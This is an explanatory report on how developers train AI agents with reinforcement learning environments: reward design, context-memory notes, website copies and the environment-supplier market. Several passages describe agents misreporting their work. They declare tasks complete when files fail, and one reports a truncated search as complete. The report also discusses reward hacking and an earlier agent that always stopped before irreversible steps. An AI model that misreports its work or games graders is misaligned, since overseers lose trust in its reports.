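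A correct solution earns 1.25 and a failure at most 0.25. The training software also rewards progress on individual turns. A turn that raises the progress score from 0.26 to 0.69 earns about 0.11, and a later turn that overwrites the finished work loses it. The software credits each turn with the rewards from that point on, minus the group's average for the same turn number, so different actions get different credit without a critic.

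Hu and colleagues checked how much this helps on 12 versions of the retail task. A model made eight attempts at each version before training and eight more after it. All 192 attempts earned zero for the final result, including one in which the model built the complete database but ran out of tokens before submitting it. The model would therefore have learned nothing from a pass-or-fail reward, but the progress scores differed within each of the 24 groups of eight attempts.

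The answers to the five questions are much the same as for a coding task, except that some of the reward comes during the task. TEV-Gym's reward is close to a sandbox-state reward, but it fits better among the checked-answer rewards because the grader compares finished files with a stored answer.

### What the training achieved

Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, for about four days. Each update used 24 attempts at each of eight tasks. Before training, the model solved 3.2% of the environments on the first attempt. That average is within the range developers ask for. But even if every task had a pass rate of 3.2%, 46% of groups of 24 attempts would contain no success.

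The resulting model, TEV-27B, was tested on 18 computing and mathematics tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark written by experts. Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that succeed, and Pass@5 is the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, before training | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| TEV-27B | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.28 | 0.28 |
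| Claude Opus 5 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

TEV-27B matches GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 on Pass@5, but its improvement from 0.17 to 0.28 came from solving only two more tasks, both in mathematics and science. The two larger models also solved their five tasks on every attempt, while TEV-27B often failed at tasks it could solve. TEV-27B is therefore most useful to someone who can run it five times and recognise a correct answer. On 18 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, its Pass@1 rose from 0.04 to 0.10, still far below Claude Opus 5's 0.52.

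The same training raised a larger model's Pass@1 on those Terminal-Bench tasks from 0.29 to 0.37 but left its Pass@5 at 0.56, so the model had become more reliable on tasks it could already solve occasionally. A comparison on a model with 9 billion parameters gives some evidence that the progress reward itself helps. The model solved two of the 18 exam tasks within five attempts after training with that reward, compared with one both before training and after training with a pass-or-fail reward. Its average score, which includes partial credit, rose from 0.25 to 0.29 with the progress reward and stayed at 0.25 with the pass-or-fail reward. The test is too small to measure the benefit precisely.

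### What partial credit gives up

A reward for progress partly replaces the final outcome with the designer's idea of how to reach it. Under the TEV-Gym formula, any successful attempt still beats any failed one. But training adjusts a model's average reward over many attempts, and there the order can reverse:

| | Success rate | Average progress when it fails | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
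| Model A | 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 × 1.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.33 |
| Model B | 20% | 0.1 | 0.2 × 1.25 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.27 |

Model B succeeds twice as often as model A but earns less. Hu and colleagues prove that this can happen only when the two success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points, which is almost always the case on tasks that models rarely solve.

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to avoid this problem. Developers can reward progress along the way without changing which behaviour is best, provided they cancel the progress score at the end. But every failed attempt then has the same total score, so the model again learns nothing from a group of failures. Hu and colleagues therefore kept the final progress score, which means that when every attempt in a group fails, the model is trained only to reach the milestones.

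T1's reward is the number of tests passed divided by 20, with no bonus for finishing. An agent that passes 19 of 20 tests gets 0.95, even if the failed test checks whether the program works at all. In TEV-Gym, a near miss like that would get at most a fifth of the reward for success. In earlier experiments with a smaller model, Yang and colleagues saw attempts keep getting longer as agents tried to pass more tests. For the larger model, they tracked the number of turns, which levelled off.

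Partial credit seems to matter less when models succeed more often. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared rewards on a travel-planning benchmark, using the same data and starting models. The smallest of their three models succeeded 33.1% of the time after training with detailed partial credit and 33.8% after training on success alone. For the largest, the figures were 62.8% and 60.9%. Before this training, the models already succeeded on 7 to 20% of the tasks, so many groups of eight attempts contained a success.

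The choice of which milestones earn credit can also affect how a model performs on other tasks. On seven sets of general knowledge questions, the largest model's average fell from 41.9% to 36.7% after training on travel planning with the detailed reward, and to 38.7% after training on success alone. A coarser reward, which gave credit only for meeting a whole category of requirements, raised the average to 42.9%.

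TEV-Gym's milestones are unusually trustworthy because the program has the correct answer before the agent starts. Hu and colleagues left out open-ended requests to improve something and tasks that need live services. Nobody can generate the correct halfway state of a sales campaign in advance, so a developer who wanted to reward progress there would have to guess which early signs lead to sales.

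### Waiting for the slowest attempt

A model usually makes many attempts at once, and the update can't start until enough have finished. To avoid waiting for the slowest, Yang and colleagues launched 560 attempts per update, used the first 512 to finish and cancelled the rest. This saves time, but the cancelled attempts came disproportionately from the hardest kinds of task, so a model gets less practice on long tasks when it needs more. Partial credit can't help, because a cancelled attempt earns no reward.

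Luo, Mao and colleagues avoided cancellations by running attempts and updates independently (*Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, 2026). Finished attempts enter a queue, and the training software takes 64 at a time while other attempts continue. Data from the slow attempts is no longer strictly on-policy, so the software records which version of the model produced each response and limits how far an update can shift that response's probability. These measures reduce the problem, but a long enough attempt would still come from a version of the model much older than the one being trained.

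### Notes that survive a full context

A long attempt can also outgrow the model's context, the text it can take into account at once. Luo and colleagues, at the Chinese retailer JD.com, built Coding Agent Memory Gym to train agents to handle this. Its four environments cover shopping, software repair, research questions and the development of machine-learning models. The limit on actions per attempt ranges from 30 to 42 across the environments, and the prompt can hold up to 30,720 tokens.

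As the context fills up, or when one part of a task ends, the environment prompts the agent to write a short file describing its progress. The environment then clears the conversation and supplies only the original instructions and the file's name. The agent has to open the file to find out what it was doing. It can also keep other notes, and all of these files last until the end of the attempt.

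In one shopping task, the customer first confirms a black phone case. Three purchases later, the customer wants a curtain in a colour that matches the earlier choices, but the agent can no longer see the conversation about the phone case. Only an agent that wrote down "black" can pick the right curtain. Note-taking doesn't need a separate reward, because useful notes increase the agent's reward for later purchases.

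Training raised a small model's average success rate in the four environments from 17.4% to 54.4%. When Luo and colleagues computed the policy update without any responses that touched the memory files, the average reached only 21.1%. Erasing the trained agent's notes the first time its context was cleared lowered its success rate by 14.1 percentage points, which shows that the agent was using them.

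Files other than progress notes can also help an agent resume its work. In one machine-learning task, the agent saved a progress note that was still an unfilled template. After its context was cleared, it read its half-finished program instead, found a bug, fixed it and submitted a valid solution.

In one training run by Yang and colleagues, a mismatched setting caused 98.3% of attempts to write a full automatic summary to fail, leaving the agents with only a fragment of their history. The agents repeated earlier work, and the average attempt at a task grew from 22 turns to 30. Someone looking only at the number of turns could have mistaken this for greater persistence.

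### How long the training episodes are

Hu and colleagues introduce their work by describing agents that run "from hours to days", but the training episodes in their system and the other two were much shorter.

| | Limits on one training attempt | Observed length |
|---|---|---|
| TEV-Gym | 64 tool calls; 65,536 tokens | Median of 19 tool calls and 30,000 tokens, before training |
| T1 | One hour for the agent | Average rising from about 10 turns to 21 during training |
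| Coding Agent Memory Gym | 30 to 42 actions | 23 and 30 actions in two published examples |

At 50 tokens a second, a model would take about 22 minutes to write the 65,536 tokens that TEV-Gym allows, excluding the time its commands take to run. When Hu and colleagues gave another model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, up to two hours for each task, its median attempt took 12.4 minutes. That is about six times as long as on the slowest earlier collection of tasks they timed, but far less than a day. For T1, generating a batch of attempts took about 16 minutes, so most attempts must have finished well within the one-hour limit.

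Commercial developers may use longer episodes. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, written when xAI's Grok 4 was current, put the average for advanced training tasks at about 100,000 tokens, or 33 minutes at the same speed. Mechanize sells training environments and was arguing for more expensive ones, but it is in a position to know. It cited evidence that such transcripts were growing about fivefold a year in length, which would have brought the average to 500,000 tokens, or nearly three hours, a year later. Alibaba's 130 turns also show that T1's average of 21 isn't a general limit.

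A model can work for longer in use than it did in training. T1 is advertised as working for more than 300 turns per task, although its training attempts averaged about 21. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it averaged 94 turns, three times as many as before reinforcement learning, and solved more tasks. But a long run doesn't always mean steady progress. On six tasks that it failed, T1 spent between 164 and 473 turns before running out of time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used 6 to 40 turns under more generous settings.

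Claims about long tasks often use another measure, the time a person would need. The evaluation organisation METR uses it to calculate a model's time horizon. METR records a model's successes and failures on tasks that take people different amounts of time and fits a curve to the results, according to *The AI Models Smart Enough to Know They're Cheating*, Web Directions' notes on an interview with METR staff. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. A model with an eight-hour horizon may need only minutes for an eight-hour task, and the figure doesn't depend on how long its training episodes were. Hu and colleagues estimate that each of their Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks takes an expert eight hours. TEV-27B solved 10% of them at the first attempt after training with a limit of 64 tool calls.

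Time horizons give a rough idea of which tasks a developer can train on. If the chance of failure is the same for every hour of human work, a model that succeeds half the time on eight-hour tasks will succeed on 0.5^5, or about 3%, of 40-hour tasks. That success rate is high enough for training, according to the people Barber and Denain interviewed. A developer could therefore train this model on tasks that take a person a full working week, even though each attempt might last only an hour or two. METR's curve has a different shape, so the longest tasks the model could train on might be more or less than five times its time horizon.

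Attempts that lasted days would be much harder to fit into this kind of training. T1 reached its best score after 110 updates of about an hour each, or roughly four and a half days. If every update had to wait for day-long attempts to finish, 110 updates would take 110 days. Running attempts and updates independently would shorten this, but many of the attempts would then come from versions of the model dozens of updates old.

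## Learning to use computers in copies of websites and office software

Coding agents work mostly through typed commands, but much office work happens in applications built for people with a mouse and keyboard, so developers also train models to use applications through the screen. Many developers use working copies of websites and business applications, where an agent can practise without consequences and a grader can check exactly what it changed. However, two of the most detailed published accounts of reinforcement learning for this purpose, from ByteDance and Microsoft, describe practice on public websites, with a language model judging success from screenshots.

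### From a screenshot to a click

*Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of web-browsing models from Microsoft. The model receives the user's request, up to three recent screenshots, the address of the current page and a record of its earlier thoughts and actions. It writes a short thought and then a single action, such as a click at the point x = 482, y = 314. The browser carries out the action, the model receives a new screenshot, and the process repeats until the model ends the task. The model can also type, scroll, ask the user a question, or save a fact such as a price for later.

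Other agents receive the page's structure as a text listing of its buttons, links and fields. They can then pick a button by name, but the listings on real websites are often irregular or incomplete. Screenshots work for anything a person can see, but they take up a lot of context. In *Orchard*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) estimate that keeping every screenshot from a 30-step attempt would fill a context of 64,000 tokens. Their agent keeps only the most recent screenshots and relies on its written reasoning for earlier steps.

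### Grading an update to a customer record

Barber and Denain found growing demand for office tasks such as updating customer records. Suppose the task is to change Maria Lopez's phone number in a copy of a sales application, which lists two people of that name at different companies. The agent has to find the right one, open her record, replace the number and click "Save". It then reports that it has finished.

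An agent's own report of success is poor evidence that it completed the task. An agent that types a number into a file but doesn't save it may still report success, and its last screenshot will look nearly right. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) often found this when it tested seven leading models on professional engineering software. Its graders reopened the files the agents had produced. Most failed attempts either ran out of turns or ended with the agent declaring the work complete when the files didn't pass.

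A developer who owns the copy can look in its database. Awadallah and colleagues save the database before and after each attempt, and a program lists every row that differs. A language model then checks that the differences match the change the task called for, with nothing else altered. In the customer-record example, the agent could report success in all four of these cases:

| What the agent did | What differs in the database | Result |
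|---|---|---|
| Changed the right record and saved it | One phone number, for the right person | Pass |
| Typed the number but didn't save it | Nothing | Fail |
| Changed the other Maria Lopez | One phone number, for the wrong person | Fail |
| Changed the right record but also deleted the email address | A phone number and an email address | Fail |

A language model still judges each attempt, but it assesses a short list of changes and doesn't have to work out from pictures what happened. Awadallah and colleagues found its verdicts more reliable than those of the model that judged attempts on live websites. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) instead uses a short program for each task, which queries the database and returns a pass or a fail.

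If a task only asks for information, the database doesn't change, so both groups instead check the agent's answer against one worked out from the database beforehand. The same copied application can therefore provide sandbox-state rewards for some tasks and checked-answer rewards for others.

### From Operator to published training methods

Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer through screenshots in October 2024. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, an agent that used a web browser. In September 2025, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, described its own training in the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025). Its platform ran several thousand virtual machines, which are complete computers simulated in software, with Windows, Linux or Android installed. The reinforcement learning that the report describes in most detail took place in web browsers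 and used three sorts of task:

- **Research questions.** The agent found answers by browsing, using screenshots alone. A language model compared each answer with a reference, so these were checked-answer rewards.
- **General website tasks.** These covered 690 public websites. They were apparently the live sites, since ByteDance describes removing pages that were inaccessible or needed a login but doesn't mention copying any. The tasks had no answer key, so UI-TARS-2 itself scored each attempt from the record of its actions and the last five screenshots.
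- **Small browser games.** A script read the score, level or remaining lives from the running game. This is a sandbox-state reward, and the only one of the three that depended directly on the state of the program.

Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on Online-Mind2Web, a test of 300 tasks on live websites, from 83.7% to 88.2%. It also helped in settings that were not the main focus of the training. The score rose from 64.6% to 73.3% on AndroidWorld, which has 116 phone tasks, and from 43.0% to 47.5% on OSWorld, which has 369 desktop tasks. At the time, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 43.9% on OSWorld, and OpenAI's computer-using agent scored 42.9%.

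The weak point is the model's grading of its own attempts. On 300 attempts labelled by people, its grading had an F1 score of 83.8, which falls with both missed successes and wrongly accepted failures. Wrongly accepted failures were relatively common. ByteDance found no substantial reward hacking when it inspected rewards by hand, and suggests that training still worked because even failed attempts contain many correct steps. This is plausible when an agent gets most steps right before making a mistake, but wrongly accepting the attempt also reinforces the mistake, such as stopping before saving.

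Orchard-GUI, the screen-using agent in *Orchard*, also learned on live websites. The paper comes from Microsoft Research, with co-authors at Columbia University and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Each attempt ran in its own browser, isolated from the others. The 4-billion-parameter model first imitated 412 successful attempts by a much larger model, then practised on 2,198 tasks with the group-relative rule. An attempt earned +1 if all its actions were in the right format and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, judged it a success from the final answer and the screenshots. It earned −1 if repeated format errors ended it, and otherwise 0. Attempts could last up to 15 steps at first and up to 30 later.

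Reinforcement learning raised Orchard-GUI's average on three web benchmarks from 52.0% to 68.4%, above the 61.2% average of the larger model it had imitated. These gains were bigger than UI-TARS-2's, but from a much lower starting point. However, language models judged success in both training and testing, so some of the improvement could come from learning what such judges accept.

Later models have overtaken Operator on ordinary web tasks. Awadallah and colleagues list its score on Online-Mind2Web as 58.3%, compared with 72.3% for their own largest model and 83.4% for an agent built on GPT-5.4. Professional software is much harder. Gao and colleagues tested seven models on it in October 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the best scored 44.7 out of 100. All seven did worse when working through the screen than when using typed commands, and only 3.6% of attempts succeeded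 on tasks that needed several applications. OSWorld also has a harder successor, OSWorld 2.0, with 108 longer tasks in 18 applications.

### Why developers build copies

A developer can use the real program instead of a copy when the software runs on the user's own machine. Gao and colleagues, for example, install real engineering software on virtual machines and restore a saved state before each attempt. A web application's data sits on its owner's servers, so this method doesn't work and the developer has to choose between the live site and a copy.

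An agent can't take back a purchase or a message on a live site, so Awadallah and colleagues barred their agent from creating accounts or posting there. A language model played the user, and a safety check ended the attempt if the agent asked this simulated user about a real login, payment or message. Practice on live sites therefore stopped just before the steps that many people would want an agent to complete.

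They built six copied applications for those steps, including an email program, a calendar and a marketplace. The agent can send the email or make the booking in these copies, and the developers reset the database afterwards. This also let them teach the new model to ask for permission before an irreversible step and then go ahead, whereas their earlier model always stopped. They excluded from the training data any attempt in which the agent took such a step without approval.

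Copies also give every attempt the same starting point, which the group-relative rule needs. If a model made 64 attempts to buy the last pair of shoes in a real online shop, only one could succeed. Thousands of simultaneous attempts would also load someone else's servers, and many sites try to block automated visitors. Peng and colleagues collected 15,601 tasks and had their larger model try each one four times. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to detect bots, blocked all four attempts at 13% of the tasks. During reinforcement learning, they had to leave blocked attempts out of the updates so that the model wouldn't learn from them. Live pages also change. For one of their benchmarks, Awadallah and colleagues had to revise 270 tasks because the dates had passed or the wording was ambiguous.

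Some website owners also object to agents. Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site, according to Barber and Denain, and in November 2025 it sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose agent can log in to a shopper's account and place orders. A federal judge barred the agent from Amazon in March 2026, but an appeals court lifted the ban on August 4. The court held that Amazon was unlikely to prove a breach of federal computer-hacking law because Perplexity's users, not the company, had accessed the site, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. The lawsuit can still continue, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. Later in August, Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block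 On Perplexity AI*.

The August ruling may not help developers who want to train agents on Amazon's site, because it depended on a customer directing the agent. No customer directs the agent in a training run, so a court could more easily find that the developer had accessed the site.

### What the copies get wrong

To build their copies, Awadallah and colleagues recorded people using a real application and gave the recordings to a coding agent, which wrote the site and its database. The first version typically lacked some features and had buttons that did nothing. People reviewed it and the agent revised it, usually three to five times.

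Chae and colleagues automated the whole process. Their coding agent worked from screenshots and took about 84 minutes per website. Each site cost about $3.60, far less than specialist suppliers charge. The agent failed on 39 of 136 sites. Four graduate students then checked a sample of the finished copies. Navigation and forms always worked, and the copies looked convincing, with an average rating of 4.7 out of 5. But search worked only 81% of the time, and the automated graders correctly judged whether a task was complete only 76% of the time. These figures are rough because the sample had only 30 cases.

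Most of the grading errors came from resets. In one task, the agent has to find the cheapest apartment in Columbus, Ohio, and the stored answer is "Reed-Hill Apartments". The listings are random data, so if the site generates new ones after a reset, another apartment may be the cheapest, and the grader would then mark a correct answer wrong. Chae and colleagues could fix such errors by running the grading programs again, but a developer who didn't notice them would train on false scores. A researcher at an AI laboratory told Barber and Denain that many website clones are too buggy to be useful.

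A copy can also lack the nuisances of a real website. *WebForge* (2026), a benchmark built from generated websites, adds pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays, which other controlled test sites leave out. An agent that has never had to dismiss a cookie notice may get stuck when one appears on a real page. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) points out that a simulation may only approximate less visible functions, such as payment processing, so an agent may struggle on a live system that looks identical.

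An experiment with search tools shows how a simulation can shape an agent's habits. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) compares an agent trained with a real search engine to one trained with a simulated engine designed to leave details out of its result summaries. At the start, both agents opened an average of 2.5 full pages per attempt. The agent with the simulated engine learned to open 4.0 because the summaries were never enough, while the other learned that they often were and opened only 1.5. The agent trained with the simulated engine also scored higher, at 50.3% compared with 45.6%. The developers intended to teach this habit, but a faulty copy can teach habits that nobody intended.

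### How well the practice carries over

Awadallah and colleagues copied four real websites (Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub), trained a model on successful attempts in the copies, and tested it on the live sites.

| Live website | Without practice in the copies | With practice in the copies |
|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 87.5% | 92.5% |
| Apple | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| Hugging Face | 59.5% | 73.0% |
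| GitHub | 75.6% | 85.4% |
| Combined | 73.4% | 83.4% |

The copies were evidently close enough to be useful, despite differences in layout, advertising and loading times. But the comparison model had trained on only a small amount of data from other sites, so some of the gain may come from having more examples. The test also covered tasks that an agent can attempt on the open web, whereas developers need copies most for payments, messages and private accounts. There is much less evidence about those, because testing an agent on real ones brings back the problem that the copies were meant to avoid.

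Chae and colleagues also found gains on live websites. One small model rose from 13% to 20% on 220 tasks, and another from 11% to 25%. The second model reached 24% when trained on existing demonstrations instead, although the researchers suspect that those demonstrations resembled the test.

In both experiments, the models learned by imitating attempts that had passed the grader. Neither group used reinforcement learning in its copies, although Chae and colleagues propose it as a next step. Faults in a copy would probably do more harm under reinforcement learning, because of reward hacking.

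### A changed state that belongs to a copy

The published methods combine real and copied surroundings in different ways:

| | Where the model practised | What the grader used | How it learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-2, website tasks | Public websites, apparently live | Actions and screenshots | Reinforcement learning |
| UI-TARS-2, games | Games in an isolated browser | Values in the running game | Reinforcement learning |
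| Orchard-GUI | Live websites | Final answer and screenshots | Reinforcement learning |
| Fara-1.5 | Live websites and copied applications | Screenshots on live sites; the database or an answer key in copies | Imitation |
| Chae and colleagues' agents | Copied websites | The database or an answer key | Imitation |

Like the question-answering agent that searched the live web, UI-TARS-2 and Orchard-GUI practised on real websites but earned no live-outcome reward, because a language model scored their work there. Copies give developers access to the database, so they can reward the agent for what it changed. Developers generally don't have that access on real websites and have to judge from the outside.

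The update to Maria Lopez's record therefore earns a sandbox-state reward. The reward depends on a change the agent made, but the new phone number is correct only because the task specifies it. Nobody calls the number, and no sale depends on it.

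## The companies that sell training environments

Before an agent can practise updating Maria Lopez's record, someone has to build the copy of the sales application, fill it with plausible customers and write the graders. DeepSeek and Alibaba say they make most of their tasks themselves, largely with automated pipelines. The big American developers also buy tasks and environments from outside. By January 2026, more than 35 companies had formed to sell them, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Most sell privately to a handful of customers, so public information about prices comes mainly from interviews.

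### Who builds them

The specialist start-ups differ mainly in the kind of work they simulate. Mechanize concentrates on software engineering, though it launched with the aim of automating the whole economy by simulating everything people do at their jobs. Halluminate simulates financial work. Plato covers customer support, accounting, human resources and healthcare administration, and pays professionals to rebuild their own jobs as simulations (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). Bespoke Labs simulates entire firms, with large codebases, support tickets, email and Slack threads (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). When Kourabi and Patel surveyed the field, almost all such companies had fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers.

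Surge, Mercor, Turing and Scale AI are older and larger. They made their money by supplying data that people had written or labelled, and they now sell environments as well. Their main advantage is that they can quickly find people with the right work experience. A task involving a bank's valuation model or a hospital's billing query needs someone who has done that job to write it and say what a good result looks like. Mercor managed 30,000 contractors in October 2025, according to Mint's *The AI startup fueling ChatGPT's expertise is now valued at $10 billion*.

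A supplier also learns a lot about its customers' plans from their orders. After Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, several rival developers mostly stopped using Scale because they didn't want Meta to see which data they needed most. Mercor's revenue quadrupled over the following months.

Prime Intellect instead publishes environments openly on its Environments Hub and pays bounties to people who contribute new ones. These include versions of well-known benchmarks, questions drawn from textbooks, and an AI research exercise in which the agent tries to speed up the training of a small language model.

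AI developers build environments in-house too, and one founder told Barber and Denain that developers had recently begun doing substantially more of this. Building in-house avoids paying a supplier's margin and keeps training priorities secret. The developer's own staff are also the obvious experts for AI research tasks. Google doesn't need to copy Docs, Sheets and Gmail, because it owns them.

### What a buyer receives

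Surge's Corecraft shows what is in the package. It simulates the customer support department of an online shop for computer parts, and Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, describe its contents. The buyer gets a container, a self-contained software package that runs the same way on any suitable machine, with five components:

- **The shop's data.** More than 2,500 records of 14 types, including customers, orders, warranties, promotions and rules on which parts fit together.
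- **A server.** It carries out the agent's tool calls and keeps track of what has changed during the episode.
- **Definitions of 23 tools.** Some only search, while others process a return or update a support ticket.
- **Background instructions.** These tell the agent its role and the shop's policies.
- **The tasks.** Each has a prompt and a rubric written by experts.

The buyer supplies the model, the computing power and the training software. During training, every attempt gets its own copy of the container.

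Much of the work goes into making the shop as awkward to use as real business systems. Its search tool returns at most ten results and gives no warning when there are more. In one task, the agent had to find every November order for a product. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ran a search that returned ten orders, the earliest from November 18, and reported them as the complete list. An experienced employee would probably have noticed that the results stopped at the limit and searched again for the first half of the month.

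Buyers use these packages mostly for reinforcement learning. An employee of one supplier said requests for this use were 10 to 20 times as common as requests for benchmarks. Training by imitation needs only one good attempt per task. One founder said developers that trail the leaders tend to prefer it because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to run. Suppliers often don't know which of these uses their customers intend.

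### Prices and contract terms

The 18 people Barber and Denain interviewed gave the most detailed account of what training environments cost around the start of 2026. The price of a website copy comes from SemiAnalysis.

| Purchase | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000; rarely, $20,000 for complex software engineering |
| Copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
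| Contract with one supplier | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

The copied application can cost less than the tasks written for it. One copy may support hundreds of tasks, and a $20,000 website used for 200 tasks adds $100 to the cost of each. A $300,000 product used for 200 tasks would add $1,500 to each, so a buyer has good reason to order many tasks in it. The buyer also keeps the copy and can train later models in it. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies for ChatGPT Agent, the successor to Operator. At $20,000 each, 300 of them would have cost $6 million.

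The premium for exclusive rights makes sense in a market with so few customers. A supplier that could sell the same tasks to four or five developers gives up the other sales when it agrees to sell to only one. Kourabi and Patel describe Anthropic as an aggressive buyer that is often a start-up's first customer, with an exclusive contract. They think it wants many competing suppliers so that ordinary environments become cheap and interchangeable. They say OpenAI buys from fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall.

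Demand is also shifting. One founder told Barber and Denain that demand for enterprise workflows, the industry's name for routine office tasks, would grow very quickly within the year. Coding remained a major source of demand, but one interviewee thought demand for mathematics tasks might be shrinking. Those tasks are cheap to make, but a founder found that training on them carried over less well to other work.

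### What a bad task costs

The purchase price understates what a developer loses on a bad task, because the developer also pays to train on it. Mechanize estimated the cost of training in August 2025. It assumed that attempts would soon average 500,000 tokens, that a model would make 64 attempts at each task, and that computing cost $15 per million tokens, the price xAI charged customers for output from Grok 4:

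500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480 per task in one training run

Developers reuse tasks across experiments and final training runs, and five uses bring the computing cost of a task to $2,400. A developer that buys 1,000 tasks at $1,000 each and uses each one five times pays $1 million for the tasks and $2.4 million to train on them. If 100 of the tasks are useless, it has wasted $100,000 on buying them and up to $240,000 on computing.

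This can make expensive tasks the better purchase. Suppose one supplier charges $1,000 and 70% of its tasks are usable, while another charges $1,500 and checks its work more carefully, so that 95% are usable:

| | Cheaper supplier | More careful supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Price per task | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| Share of tasks that are usable | 70% | 95% |
| Purchase cost per usable task | $1,429 | $1,579 |
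| Purchase and computing cost per usable task | $4,857 | $4,105 |

The supplier with the lower purchase price is more expensive once computing is included. In this example, the more careful supplier is the better choice whenever computing costs more than $400 per task.

The $2,400 figure depends on some generous assumptions. Mechanize attributes the 64 attempts per task to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero gives 16, which would reduce the total to $600. The price of Grok 4 also includes xAI's margin. If running the model costs a third of what customers pay, the total falls further, to $200, and the cheaper supplier is the better buy. Mechanize answers that a developer could have sold the same computing power to customers at full price. That is true only while customers are waiting for it, as they apparently are at Anthropic. The company's prospectus describes demand in excess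 of its computing capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

A developer also doesn't have to use a bad task five times. If every attempt fails, the developer can see the fault in the first run and drop the task. A task that allows reward hacking is harder to spot because the scores look good. One founder told Barber and Denain that checking for this takes many rounds of revision. That work probably accounts for a good part of the price of a well-made task.

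### The market by late 2026

The supplier Halluminate had nine employees when it raised $30 million in October 2026. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, said that four of the top five American developers of closed models were paying customers. He put annualised revenue in the mid-eight figures, based on a quarter's delivered and paid work, and said the company was profitable (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*). If annualised revenue is about $50 million, that is more than $5 million per employee. However, losing one customer could cost the company a large part of its income.

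Halluminate finds material for its training environments by testing where current models fail. In August 2026, it published a benchmark of 88 tasks based on anonymised private-equity deals, in which an agent examines a company before its purchase. One task asks the agent to mark up a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes, while the terms of the deal keep changing. The agent has to follow the latest instructions and leave the agreed clauses alone. The best of seven leading models averaged 51% across the benchmark. The models often left out required changes or relied on information that a later message had replaced. Halluminate can build training environments around failures like these and sell them to the models' developers.

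Larger companies have begun to buy the specialists. Deeptune, which simulates workplaces, raised $43 million in March 2026 and agreed four months later to join Mercor. Mercor's annualised gross revenue had reached $2 billion in June, double its level earlier in the year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Reportedly Explores Stake in AI Data Provider Mercor At $20B Valuation*. In November it raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation from investors including the chipmaker Nvidia, as CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026) reports. Nvidia also buys training data from Mercor, Turing and Scale AI for its own open models. Mercor's revenue and valuation figures cover its whole business, which includes paying experts to write and assess answers as well as environments.

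Scale AI wrote in February 2026 that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved reinforcement learning environments, one of the few indications of how the mix is changing. This is a count of projects, some of which may be small, and the company had already lost much of its business with the leading developers. But it fits the pattern at other suppliers. Plato raised $16 million in October, and Bespoke Labs announced in July that it had raised a total of $40 million. The training company micro1 said in October that it would spend $1 billion on data from businesses to build practice environments.

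Some investors in these companies work for the buyers. Researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have invested personally in Halluminate, and employees of the same three companies have invested in Bespoke Labs. They are well placed to judge which environments are useful, but they also stand to gain if their employers buy from the startups they invested in.

### Anthropic's billion dollars

In September 2025, the technology publication The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. This is the best-known figure for the market, and later accounts sometimes misreport it as a budget or as money spent.

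Anthropic's prospectus for its 2026 share offering provides a rough check on the figure. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) reports that the company spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses. Spending on environments would have had to come out of the remaining $5.3 billion, along with salaries, marketing and everything else. In the first half of 2026, computing and infrastructure cost another $8.95 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

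Anthropic could therefore have afforded to spend a billion dollars a year on environments, which would have been about 8% of what it was spending on computing for research and internal use at the rate of early 2026. Environment purchases presumably fall under research and development, but the cost categories don't list them separately, so the figures don't show whether Anthropic spent that much. The figures do support the expectation of Barber and Denain, who cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026, that computing would remain a far larger expense than environments.

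### Whether practice in one shop helps elsewhere

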